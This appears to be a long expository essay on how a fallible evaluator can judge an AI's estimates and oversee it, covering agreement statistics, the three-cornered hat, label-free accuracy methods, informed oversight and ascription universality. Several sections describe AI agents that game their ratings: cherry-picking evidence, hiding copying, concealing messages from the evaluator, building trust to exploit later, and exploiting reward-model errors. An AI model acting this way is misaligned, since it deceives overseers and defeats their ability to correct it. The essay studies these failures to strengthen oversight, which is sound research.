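If an evaluator who is right 80 per cent of the time scores methods by how often they agree with him, a perfect method will score 80 per cent and a copy of himself will score 100 per cent, so he would prefer the copy.

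Suppose instead that the method is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of his. Out of 100 decks, only the method is right on 18 (0.9 × 0.2), and only he is right on 8 (0.1 × 0.8). Their answers differ on these 26 decks, and the method is right on 18 of them, or 69 per cent. Under Elga's rule for disagreements, he should therefore have 31 per cent confidence in his own answer when the two differ, unless he knows something special about the case. When their answers match, they are right on 72 decks out of 74, or 97 per cent.

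*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) rearranges the equation to show when agreement is a good measure of accuracy. The method's accuracy minus its agreement rate equals the evaluator's error rate minus twice the rate of shared errors. Agreement therefore equals accuracy if the method repeats exactly half of the evaluator's errors, understates it if the method repeats fewer, and overstates it if the method repeats more. In the paper's example, the method and the evaluator each get two of four questions wrong, and they share one of those errors. They agree on half the questions, which matches the method's accuracy even though the evaluator is wrong half the time.

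Agreement is stronger evidence that both answers are right when a question has many possible answers, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer. For the same reason, a matching mistake suggests a common cause.

### Using known answers and later outcomes

The most direct way for the engineer to tell whether he or the method has the smaller error is to check both against the actual cost of some jobs. He might take twenty finished repairs, estimate each from the original inspection photographs, run the AI's method on the same jobs and compare both with the final bills. The method looks up past bills, so he has to remove the bill for each repair before the method estimates it. He should also leave out jobs he remembers. If he multiplies the two errors on each repair and averages the results, he also gets an estimate of the shared error, which he can use to interpret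 disagreements on new programmes. The comparison will be misleading if the finished repairs were simpler than the ones he now has to price.

For yes-or-no questions, he needs to find the right answer only where he and the method disagree. In the example of 100 decks, he could have contractors open up the 26 in dispute. The method would be right on 18 of them and he would be right on 8, so the method gets 10 more of the 100 decks right than he does. This works however many errors they share, because a deck that both get wrong lowers both scores equally. He can't learn how accurate either of them is this way, because he never checks the 74 decks on which they agree.

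The known answers don't have to be perfect. A final bill with random clerical errors still ranks the two approaches correctly on average if its errors are unrelated to theirs. Hotta and colleagues say that forecasters can reasonably assume this about errors in weather observations, although many parts of the world have few observations to compare with.

The engineer will eventually have the bills for the current programmes, which cover the kind of work he cares about. But the estimate the agency adopts can influence the bill. If the estimate is low, postponing repairs brings the bill down towards it. If it is high, contractors may find ways to spend the surplus. Either way, the adopted estimate looks more accurate than it was. The engineer can reduce this effect by adding the cost of postponed repairs to the bill and subtracting the cost of work that wasn't in the original plan.

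### Adding a third estimate

If the engineer has no true answers, he can use a third estimator. Suppose a consultant prices the same programmes, and all three make unrelated errors. There are now three pairs, and each pair's expected squared disagreement is the sum of two mean squared errors. Three equations with three unknowns have a simple solution, known as the "three-cornered hat":

*method's mean squared error = ½ × (method–engineer + method–consultant − engineer–consultant)*

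Each term in the brackets is a mean squared disagreement. The first two terms add up to twice the method's error plus the engineer's and the consultant's errors, and subtracting the last term removes the engineer's and the consultant's errors. The formulas for the engineer and the consultant follow the same pattern.

Suppose the squared disagreements are 25 between the method and the engineer, 13 between the method and the consultant, and 20 between the engineer and the consultant. The method's mean squared error is (25 + 13 − 20) / 2 = 9, the engineer's is (25 + 20 − 13) / 2 = 16, and the consultant's is (13 + 20 − 25) / 2 = 4. Taking square roots gives typical errors of $3 million, $4 million and $2 million. As a shortcut, Vogelzang and Stoffelen identify the best of the three as the one outside the pair that disagrees most, which here is the consultant.

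If the engineer only wants to know whether the method is better than he is, he can subtract his formula from the method's. The disagreement between him and the method cancels, leaving 13 − 20 = −7, which is also 9 − 16. The consultant acts as an outside evaluator and can rank the two even if he is worse than both.

The result depends on the consultant's errors being unrelated to the others'. The table shows what happens if the consultant's errors are related to the engineer's. In the second row, the expected product of their errors is 5. In the third, both leave out hidden corrosion, so their estimates are each $3 million too low on every programme, but their other errors are unrelated.

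| Case | Squared disagreements (method–engineer, method–consultant, engineer–consultant) | True mean squared errors (method, engineer, consultant) | Estimates from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 25, 13, 20 | 9, 16, 4 | 9, 16, 4 |
| Expected product of 5 | 25, 13, 10 | 9, 16, 4 | 14, 11, −1 |
| Both miss hidden corrosion | 34, 22, 20 | 9, 25, 13 | 18, 16, 4 |

In the second and third rows, the engineer appears better than the method but is much worse. The −1 in the second row is at least a sign that something is wrong. *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018) proves that when one of the three estimates is negative, the other two must be positive and larger in size, so at most one can be negative. But the ranking can also reverse when no estimate is negative. If the product of the engineer's and consultant's errors has expected value P, the method's estimate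 rises by P and the other two fall by P. In this example, the ranking reverses once P passes 3.5, but the consultant's estimate becomes negative only once P passes 4.

The third row is more worrying because all three estimates look plausible. Only the method includes the cost of corrosion, and the formula counts the distance between its estimate and the other two as the method's error. If all three missed the corrosion, the omission would shift their estimates together and leave the disagreements between them unchanged.

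Adding more consultants won't solve this on its own. Each pair of estimators gives one equation but also one unknown expected product, so N estimators give N(N − 1)/2 of each. The N mean squared errors are also unknown, so there are always N more unknowns than equations. The engineer needs some true answers or a reason to believe that particular estimators don't share errors. The consultant is a poor choice if he trained in the same office and uses the same price table. Someone who prices repairs from contractors' payroll records might be less accurate but more useful.

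### Where the formula comes from

An early version of the formula comes from statistics for measuring instruments. *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability* (O'Bryon, 1977), a US Army report, reproduces estimators that Grubbs published in 1948 to separate an instrument's error from real variation in the thing measured, including in destructive tests, which can't be repeated on the same item. The three-instrument formula uses variances and covariances of the readings. It is algebraically the same as the one above, except that it ignores any constant bias.

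Grubbs also had a version for two instruments, which estimates an instrument's error variance as the variance of its readings minus their covariance with the other instrument's readings. Because random errors widen the spread of readings, this can separate the two instruments' errors without a third if the errors are unrelated to the true values. But if a method gives every programme the same average cost, its variance and covariance are both zero, so its estimated error is zero too. The AI's method averages the bills of similar bridges, so its error could be underestimated for the same reason. Rieckh and Anthes also found that a constant bias of 10 per cent in one data set badly distorted the results of a related two-set method but had little effect on the three-set one.

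The three-cornered hat became well known through atomic clocks. Measuring a clock's steadiness requires comparing it with another clock, which is unsteady too. In 1974, Gray and Allan, in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, simulated eight clocks, one of them about ten times as steady as the others over a day. Using only the time differences between pairs of clocks, they estimated the steadiest clock's performance and came very close to the true value. They averaged the results from all 21 groups of three that included that clock, giving less weight to groups with noisier clocks. Gray and Allan didn't consider the need for independence a serious limitation, because laboratories isolate important clocks from one another. Human experts and AI systems are rarely isolated in that way, because they learn from the same books, records and websites.

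Later clock researchers had to deal with correlated errors. *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations* (2000) warns that these correlations can make the estimates misleading or even negative, and tests a method that accounts for them on clocks at the US Naval Observatory. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013), on catalogues of astronomical radio sources, also says that the original method often fails because of correlations, and that the main task is to estimate them reliably.

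Rieckh and Anthes tested how shared errors affect the formula's estimates. They took 1,460 humidity profiles as the truth, generated three imperfect versions and made the errors of two of them increasingly correlated. The estimated typical errors were within about 10 per cent of the true ones at correlations up to 0.2, and within about 25 per cent at around 0.3. A 10 per cent error doesn't change the ranking if one approach is twice as accurate as the other, but it can if the two are close. With only 146 profiles, the estimates were much noisier.

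In meteorology, a related method called triple collocation also corrects for differences of scale, such as an instrument that always reads 10 per cent low. Vogelzang and Stoffelen note a complication about what counts as "truth". Two instruments may both detect small-scale detail that a coarser third one can't, and the calculation then treats this real detail as a shared error. Likewise, if the engineer and the consultant include the cost of diverting traffic and the AI doesn't, their estimates will share an item that may or may not belong in the budget. He should also decide whether it belongs when he defines the question.

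### Estimating accuracy without labels

Statisticians developed a parallel method for categorical answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which several observers answer the same question and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each observer a table, now usually called a confusion matrix, of the probability that they give each answer for each possible true answer. The table distinguishes an observer whose errors are mostly missed illnesses from one whose errors are mostly false diagnoses.

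The calculation starts with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote, and estimates every observer's error rates as if those answers were correct. It then uses the error rates to work out how probable each answer is for each patient, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably. Dawid and Skene call this procedure, the EM algorithm, a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting error rates.

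An example with three estimators and a yes-or-no question shows how accuracy can be calculated from agreement alone. Suppose the method, the engineer and the consultant are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors that are equally likely on a "yes" and a "no". The method and engineer then agree on 74 per cent of decks, the method and consultant on 66 per cent, and the engineer and consultant on 62 per cent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each result is the product of two estimators' scores, where an estimator's score is twice its accuracy minus 1. Multiplying the two results that involve the method and dividing by the third gives the square of the method's score, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The method's score is therefore 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90 per cent. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for the engineer and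 70 per cent for the consultant.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same product pattern in the covariances between many classifiers to estimate their accuracies efficiently. The agreement rates in the example would be the same if all three estimators were wrong as often as they are now right, so the estimate requires assuming that most of them do better than chance.

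Shared errors distort these estimates as much as they do in the three-cornered hat. Suppose the engineer and consultant make many of the same mistakes and agree on 80 per cent of decks instead of 62, while their true accuracies and their agreement with the method stay the same. The calculation would then estimate the engineer's accuracy at 97 per cent instead of the true 80, and the method's at 75 per cent instead of the true 90. Because all the estimates are possible accuracies, they would not reveal the error.

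Researchers now apply Dawid and Skene's model to panels of LLM judges, which often make the same mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that the model assumes the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. The paper also notes that a simple measure of how divided the votes are gives a unanimously wrong panel the same score as a unanimously right one.

The model can also be a poor fit for graded scores. On a ten-point scale, each judge's table contains 90 separate probabilities, which take a lot of data to estimate. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if quality varies continuously, a model that sorts it into classes leaves some error that more items can't remove. This applies to the engineer's "three out of ten", because the quality of estimates varies continuously.

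Without a third estimator, we can sometimes use a second population instead. Suppose the engineer and the method both judge decks on the coast, where many need replacing, and inland, where few do. In each region, we can measure how often both say yes, both say no, only the engineer says yes and only the method does. These four shares add up to 100 per cent, so each region gives us three independent figures, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: two error rates each for the engineer and the method, and the true share of bad decks in each region. Epidemiologists call this the Hui–Walter approach, and *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts it to machine-learning classifiers. The approach requires the error rates to be the same in both populations, which might not hold here if salt causes a kind of corrosion that the engineer is especially bad at spotting.

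With only one population, there are three figures for five unknowns, so earlier knowledge has to supply the rest. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that once caught 93 per cent of positive cases and cleared 89 per cent of negative ones. Months later, its users suspect that the data have changed. They train a second classifier on the original data, take both classifiers' old test results as uncertain starting assumptions, and update these using the pattern of agreement between the two on the new data. The engineer could treat his own record in the same way, but the fewer constraints the new data supply, the more the answer depends on his starting assumptions.

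Logical constraints can also help estimate error. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement between classifiers with rules about which answers can be true together, such as that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. When a set of predictions breaks a rule, at least one must be wrong. Without any labelled examples, the method estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four real data sets. The engineer can apply similar rules to costs. If an estimator prices a programme at less than the total for the bridges it contains, the engineer knows before the bills arrive that at least one of those figures is wrong. However, an estimator who leaves hidden corrosion out of every bridge can pass all such checks.

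## What the evaluator must know for the judgement to be sound

The engineer's judgement is harder if the AI chooses what to propose with his rating in mind, because a fault he overlooks can then earn it a good rating as well as a real improvement can. In 2016, Christiano wrote that this does no harm if the evaluator is strictly better informed than the agent, meaning that he knows everything it knows and usually more. An agent that maximises its expected rating will then do about as well as one that maximises real quality.

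### Why better information is enough

Suppose the AI has to choose between patching a bridge deck and replacing it. Patching is worth 10 points if the steel is sound and nothing if it is corroded, while replacement is worth 6 points either way. The AI and the engineer have both read records that indicate a 30 per cent chance of corrosion. The AI therefore expects patching to be worth 7 points, and would patch the deck if it cared only about the bridge.

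The engineer has also seen a sample drilled from the deck, but the AI doesn't know the result. Of 100 bridges with records like these, 20 would give a bad sample, and 18 of those would be corroded. The other 80 would give a good sample, and 12 of those would be corroded. The engineer rates each option at the value he expects it to have. After a bad sample, he thinks the steel has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, so he rates patching at 1. After a good sample, he puts the chance at 85 per cent, so he rates patching at 8.5. He rates replacement at 6 in both cases.

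The AI can't tell which sample the evaluator saw, so the rating it expects for patching is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 7. It also thinks patching is worth 7, so aiming for a good rating leads it to the same choice as aiming for a good bridge.

The general argument uses the law of iterated expectations. Let U(y) be the real quality of an action y, Eᴬ the agent's expectation and Eᴮ the evaluator's. The rating is Eᴮ[U(y)], and the agent's expectation of that rating is:

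*Eᴬ[Eᴮ[U(y)]] = Eᴬ[U(y)]*

The agent's best guess at what a better-informed evaluator thinks is the same as its own best guess at the truth. This holds if the evaluator has all the agent's information, both started from the same prior probabilities, and the evaluator reports what he really expects.

The AI is still limited by its own knowledge. If the engineer made the choice himself, he would replace the deck after a bad sample and patch it after a good one, for an average of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8.5 = 8 points. The AI gets only 7, but his rating hasn't made its choice any worse.

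Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the requirement in a way that allows for an imperfect evaluator. The rating has to be an "efficient" estimate of quality relative to the agent, which in effect means the agent can't predict which way the rating will be wrong. If the engineer is harsh on some days and generous on others, and the AI can't tell which day it is, his moods don't affect its choice. If neither knows about a kind of corrosion, the AI may choose badly, but it can't be doing so to exploit his ignorance.

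The condition can also hold approximately. Suppose that, as far as the agent can tell, the expected rating of every option is within half a point of its expected quality. At worst, the agent overvalues the option it picks by half a point and undervalues the best one by half a point, so it loses one point of expected quality.

### What the agent knows about its own proposal

Now suppose the AI has found an old maintenance report showing that the deck is corroded, while the engineer has seen neither the report nor a sample. He rates patching at 7 and replacement at 6. The AI knows patching is worthless, but it will patch the deck if it wants the higher rating. The engineer may know far more about bridges than the AI, but that doesn't help him here because only the AI knows the deck is corroded.

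The evaluator could ask for every document the AI has read. That would be enough for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who instantly works out everything that follows from the evidence. Real reasoners need time and effort to work things out, and two people with the same documents will work out different things.

Christiano illustrates this with an agent that has to draw a picture. It copies an existing picture with some modifications, which is a bad result if the user wanted something original. The agent had to look at only one picture, but to rule out copying, an evaluator has to consider every picture the agent might have copied, so he may fail even if he is much smarter than the agent. If there are a billion candidates and he has time to compare the drawing with a million of them, chosen at random, he catches one copy in a thousand. A good image search would help him with close copies, but less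 with a drawing that borrows only another artist's composition or idea.

The engineer could face the same problem with the AI's cost estimates. Suppose the AI picks 12 comparable repairs from a file of 400 and averages their final bills. It could reach a chosen estimate by picking 12 repairs whose bills average to that figure, and still describe each repair truthfully. The engineer could read all 12 bills and find nothing wrong. He would have to go through the other 388 repairs to discover that the AI had passed over better matches.

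Arbital gives some examples where the difficulty is easier to analyse. In one, an agent solves a Sudoku but hands over only part of its solution, and the evaluator wants to reward partial solutions that someone could complete. He can solve the puzzle himself, but most of the solutions he finds are inconsistent with the agent's part, so he can't use them to judge it. Another example uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The evaluator wants a string that the function produces from an input beginning with 111. The agent can easily compute one by starting from such an input, but the evaluator has no way to recognise that the string meets this condition.

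In a third example, an agent produces pictures of cats that may contain hidden messages. If the evaluator can't detect the messages, he has to give every picture the same score, so he either fails to reward the agent for clean pictures or rewards it for pictures with messages.

An agent can learn such things without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's parameters to earn more reward, and being able to reason about the world helps it do so. The evaluator can study the same training data, but Christiano sees no guarantee that his explicit procedure will capture everything the agent has learned from it.

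The stakes are higher when the agent's job is to protect someone. In another of Christiano's examples, a user wants an AI to defend a computer system and rewards it when the system doesn't appear to have been attacked. The user might watch all the data that crosses the network and still understand almost none of it, so an attack could pass as ordinary traffic. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and may "know" that someone has tampered with them, even though the picture looks fine.

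*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, corrects a similar assumption in the theory of when an AI would let people turn it off. Earlier work assumed that people know everything the AI knows. The paper instead models people and the AI as having different information, because AIs might have vast amounts of private information in many of the cases where shutdown matters most.

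### "Had I thought of it myself"

The simplest response is to give a low rating to any action whose rationale the evaluator can't understand. Christiano objects that this rules out actions that have good consequences for reasons that are hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on such actions. Giving the evaluator more help might not solve the problem, because by the time he can understand one of these actions, the agent may have found others that are even harder to understand.

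In an online discussion with Christiano, one of his readers proposed a different test, in which the overseer asks how much he would approve of the action if he had thought of it himself. He would sometimes approve of an action with bad consequences that he hadn't foreseen, but the same could happen if he made all the decisions without any AI. The reader suggested that the test should be acceptable if it is no more dangerous than ordinary human decision-making.

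Christiano replied that people who devise a sophisticated decision themselves understand why it works, whereas someone judging a finished proposal may not. He allowed exceptions for a person who finds a great action by luck or by running a very powerful search over possible actions, and he considers such a search dangerous for the same reason that the AI's proposal is.

The 12 comparable repairs show a flaw in the reader's test. If the engineer imagines that he chose them himself, he will assume they were chosen as the closest matches, because that is how he would have done it, and so judge them a good choice. But the AI may have chosen them because of the total they produce, and the test leads the engineer to ignore that possibility.

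Christiano had said that overseers sometimes approve of an action because similar actions have worked before, and that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out. The reader replied that people who reason this way about their own decisions don't always understand why those decisions work either. He imagined protecting a network with an imperfect attack detector. He tries various measures, and one happens to fool the detector into reporting no attack when there is one. He takes this as a success and does much more of the same.

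This is a good objection to Christiano's sharp contrast between devising and judging, but he already concedes much of it. He accepts that an evaluator who relies on past success runs these risks even if he rates each action before seeing how it turns out. The remaining difference is largely one of scale. Suppose one measure in 10,000 fools the detector. A person who tries five measures has a 0.05 per cent chance of finding one that does, while a training process that tries a million will find about a hundred and reward them all.

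### Rejecting or accepting what one doesn't understand

Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that the evaluators can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it works, which may be unsafe. Or they can refuse because they don't understand it, and permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

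In MONA, the Google DeepMind training method in which an overseer rates each step in advance, the overseer tends not to reward steps that look strange. David Lindner, who worked on it, explained why on the podcast AXRP (2025). An agent that plans to cheat over several steps must first set up the cheat, and the set-up usually looks very strange for the task. The overseer may not recognise the plan, but sees no reason to reward the odd step. The same caution counts against a step that looks strange because it is brilliant, as Move 37 did.

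An evaluator who knew how often strange proposals turn out badly could easily choose between accepting them all and refusing them all. Suppose a good proposal gains 5 points and a bad one loses 100. Accepting them all gains points on average as long as fewer than about 5 per cent are bad. If 2 per cent are bad, accepting 100 proposals gains an average of 98 × 5 − 2 × 100 = 290 points.

The share of flawed proposals that the evaluator receives can rise if the agent selects proposals for their ratings. Suppose the agent drafts 50 proposals, each with a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it look slightly better than the rest. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. The agent submits the draft the evaluator will rate highest, so the evaluator receives a flawed proposal 64 per cent of the time. He therefore can't rely on a record from proposals that weren't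 selected this way.

It is also hard to say what it means to accept only what one understands. Every action has many consequences that the evaluator can't foresee. The engineer understands what it means to close a lane for repairs, but he doesn't know every delay it will cause. He needs a way to decide which gaps in his knowledge matter. Christiano worries about the gaps that the agent itself could fill.

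### Looking inside, explanations and penalties

One remedy is to let the evaluator see how the agent arrived at its action. If the agent copied a picture by looking it up, a log can show him which picture it was. Some neural networks have an attention mechanism that weights the parts of the input used at each step, and these weights may also reveal the source. But if the agent memorised the picture during training, the copy comes from its parameters and no lookup appears in the log. Arbital notes that the evaluator then has to understand something about the agent's mental architecture, and that a solution less dependent on how a particular agent works would be preferable.

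Another remedy is to train the agent to explain its actions. This works well when there is a short proof that an action is good. The agent can show the completed Sudoku, or its input to the one-way function, and the evaluator can check either quickly. A comment on the Arbital page points out that for the cat pictures, there can be a proof that a picture contains a message, but no short proof that it contains none. Realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is getting the agent to volunteer the ones against its own proposal.

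Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines Christiano's suggestion that the agent could maximise the sum of two scores, one for the action and one for how informative its explanation is. The scores conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the action's rating. The comment on Arbital adds that an agent rewarded this way will choose actions partly because they give it a lot to explain.

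An example shows how both problems can arise together. Suppose the evaluator rates an original picture at 7, a copy at 9 if he doesn't know it is a copy, and at 2 if he does. Naming the source of a copy counts as one unit of information. Explaining an original counts as 0.2 units, because there is less to reveal. The table shows the agent's total reward for different values of a unit.

| Reward per unit of information | Copy, source hidden | Copy, source revealed | Original, explained |
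|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 9 | 14 | 9.4 |

The agent copies whatever the reward for information, hiding the copying when the reward is low and admitting it when the reward is high. An original would beat a hidden copy only if a unit of information were worth more than 10 points, and would beat a confessed copy only if a unit were worth less than 6.25, so no reward makes the original the best choice. With other numbers, a range of rewards can work, but the evaluator would have to know roughly how much the agent gains from concealment to find it. An agent may also learn to give an explanation that people would find believable instead of the true one.

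*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, another proposal on Saunders's website, accepts that the evaluator will usually miss a forbidden action. He needs only a method that catches it occasionally, and he makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. This is Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. An evaluator who catches one copied picture in a thousand must set the penalty at about 9,000 points to cancel the 9 points the agent earns for each one that goes undetected.

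With penalties this large, even rare false alarms can make copying the better strategy. If the evaluator also wrongly flags one original in a thousand, an agent that draws originals can expect about 7 − 9 = −2 points per picture, while one that copies can expect about zero. Rare penalties also give the agent little to learn from. An agent that copied 500 pictures in a row would have a 61 per cent chance of never being caught.

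The evaluator can sometimes limit what the agent is able to know instead. In one of Arbital's examples, the agent should produce a random string, and the evaluator could require it to use a provably random procedure. Arbital doubts that this extends to very different problems. The engineer can do something similar for the bridges by fixing the rule for choosing comparable repairs before the AI opens the bills, so that it can't pick the 12 that suit it. He gives up some accuracy by doing this, since a fixed rule can't allow for justified exceptions.

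### Ascription universality

Christiano's most ambitious answer is to describe an evaluator who meets the original condition and then look for ways to build one. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he calls the required property ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any simpler computation, including the one that produced the action being evaluated.

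He first has to decide what a computation believes. For the evaluator, he uses its answers to questions in a fixed language such as English. The agent might answer dishonestly, so he considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a chess program makes a move, we can assume it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, we can say it knows the number is prime.

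It is reasonable to ascribe knowledge to a program only if the program, rather than the ascription, does the work of finding the answer. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Christiano has no precise test for which ascriptions are reasonable, and calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

He next defines what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. It would be too strict to require more accurate beliefs about everything, because even a true piece of information can push some beliefs the wrong way. If the engineer learns that a bridge has new paint, he may reasonably become more confident that the steel is sound, and this bridge may be the exception. Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the point of view of an onlooker. Let E be the onlooker's expectations, E₁ the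 evaluator's and E₂ the agent's. E₁ dominates E₂ if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs:

*E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]*

The property Φ stands for whatever the onlooker has learned about what the evaluator and the agent believe. The equation requires that, once he has learned it, his estimate of X equals his estimate of what the evaluator expects X to be, even if he has learned about the agent's beliefs too.

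The engineer estimated the steel bridge repair at $460,000, and the AI estimated it at $800,000. An onlooker who hears both estimates and still expects the repair to cost $460,000 is treating the engineer as dominating the AI, at least on this question. If he expects a cost in between, he must think the AI knows something the engineer doesn't. Anyone who has heard about the hidden corrosion would think this, so from their point of view the engineer doesn't dominate the AI.

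An evaluator epistemically dominates a computation C if its beliefs dominate those that any reasonable procedure would ascribe to C. No single evaluator can dominate every computation, because some computation is always more sophisticated, so Christiano considers a family of evaluators A[C] whose power can grow with C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He is mostly interested in evaluators only slightly more powerful than C, since otherwise overseeing a system would take far more resources than running it.

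With such an evaluator, the original argument works again. The reward for each action is the quality the evaluator expects, and the agent picks the action with the highest reward. The onlooker trusts the evaluator's expectations over the agent's, whatever he learns about either, so he also expects that action to be the best. If the agent knows that its picture is a copy, the evaluator knows this too and can give it a lower reward.

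The definition is subjective, which limits what it can guarantee. A family that is universal from one person's point of view may not be from another's, because an onlooker who knows a fact will require the evaluator to know it too. Christiano says a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Even then, the onlooker only expects that the agent won't trick the evaluator, and he could be wrong. Christiano thinks this is good enough because the aim is to remove a specific reason for expecting disaster. He would still prefer a definition that didn't depend on the onlooker.

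Ascription universality also bears on the dispute about relying on what worked before. Suppose a program searches through many simple rules for labelling pictures, keeps one that does well on past examples and applies it to new ones. Even if nobody understands the rule, its record is a good reason to believe what it implies about a new picture, so a universal evaluator can't ignore it. Christiano allows the evaluator to use the rule simply because it works. But the evaluator has to know more if the rule reflects further facts that nobody can check against the same record. In the worst case, a system gives correct answers to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. An evaluator who knew only its excellent record would not know about this plan, which is the most important fact about the system.

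Some knowledge is hard to extract even from a system that isn't hiding anything. Christiano imagines a program that answers questions by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, we could say the program has extensive beliefs about them, but it stores those beliefs as the positions of atoms. The evaluator would have to find a hypothesis that connects the atoms to the people, and test it by how well it explains other things he knows about Alice and Bob.

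Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, adds in *nuances with ascription universality* that examining the finished agent may not be enough. A training process could search for a way to deceive the evaluator and store the result in the agent as a fixed table of responses. We wouldn't normally say that a table believes anything, so the evaluator could dominate the agent and still miss the deception. Hubinger proposes also counting the beliefs of any system that helped create the agent.

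Nobody has shown that a practical evaluator meets this standard. One of Christiano's candidates is a debate between two AI systems, judged by a human. The debaters train alongside the system under review and can refer to its training data. He does not consider any of his practical candidates plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

For simple methods, however, an ordinary evaluator may come close. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to past data. It can produce a better model than a person would design by hand, but he thinks the model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The AI's original way of pricing repairs, which used a fixed rule for choosing similar bridges, is much the same, and the engineer can learn everything about it from the rule and the bills. If the roads agency replaced it with a large neural network trained on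 those bills, the engineer could read them all and still not know what the network had learned.

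## Training a system on the judgement

A flaw in the engineer's judgement leads to one bad choice when his verdict only settles which estimate the town uses. But if developers use his verdicts to reward an AI, it tries many approaches during training, and training reinforces the ones he scores highly, so the AI can learn to rely on the flaw. For example, an evaluator who scores methods by how well they agree with him rates a copy of himself above a perfect method, so training on his scores pushes a system towards copying him.

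The problem grows as the AI searches more. Suppose the engineer misjudges each kind of proposal by a fixed amount, and these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the AI tries equally good kinds, he overrates his favourite by about 0.6 points on average when there are two kinds and about 3.2 points when there are a thousand.

### Three ways to turn a verdict into a reward

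The simplest training signal is closeness to the evaluator's own output. Developers record the evaluator doing the task many times, then adjust the system so that it is more likely to produce what he did. He doesn't have to judge anything, but the developers have to choose a measure of closeness, and a crude one treats all differences alike. If the AI copies the engineer's report but changes the total from $4.0 million to $9.0 million, a measure that counts differing characters will rate the two reports as nearly identical.

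Developers don't have to choose the measure in advance if they use a discriminator, a second model that sees outputs from both the evaluator and the system and estimates the probability that each came from the evaluator. That probability is the system's reward. As the system improves, developers retrain the discriminator, which can then detect subtler differences, such as a total that doesn't match the items above it. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm works in much the same way. According to Arbital's page on it, a discriminator trained only against the system's latest strategy can end up following it through the same cycle of strategies, so it should train against all the earlier ones too.

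A discriminator doesn't help with differences it can't detect. If the evaluator draws original pictures and the system modifies existing ones, the discriminator may not be able to tell them apart. Developers can't solve this by showing the discriminator how each picture was made, because that would reveal which ones the system made.

In approval-based training, the evaluator rates the system's outputs instead of demonstrating the task. He can't rate millions of them, so developers often train another model to predict his ratings and use the predictions as the reward. The system can then exploit that model's errors as well as his.

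### The block-stacking robot

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives an example in which imitation fails badly. A human teaches a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in about 3 seconds 95 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can succeed only if it takes 10 seconds, but it can drop the pile almost exactly as the human does.

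If the robot always drops the pile, it matches the human in 5 per cent of trials. If it always stacks slowly, it never matches him, because he never takes 10 seconds. Mixing the two gives a match rate in between, so the robot imitates the human best by dropping the pile every time.

More sophisticated measures of closeness don't help. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the human's, it is infinite if the robot ever does something the human never does, such as stacking slowly. But a robot that always fails has a divergence of only ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

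A discriminator also rewards failure more than slow success. Suppose it is trained on 100 trials by the human and 100 by a robot that collapses every time. The human accounts for 5 of the 105 collapses, so the discriminator gives each collapse a probability of 5/105, or 4.8 per cent, of being human. A slow success can only come from the robot, so it gets a probability of zero and no reward.

For approval, suppose the evaluator gives 10 points for a quick tower, 8 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse.

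| What the robot does | Chance of matching the human | Reward from the discriminator | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drops the pile | 5% | 0.048 | 0 |
| Always stacks in 10 seconds | 0% | 0 | 8 |

Only approval ranks the two correctly, because the evaluator can value a slow tower even though he never builds one. But a robot trained on approval may learn to build towers that look stable from where he is sitting but aren't. An imitator has no reason to learn this, since the human never does it. To prevent this, the evaluator has to know more than the robot does about what the robot has done.

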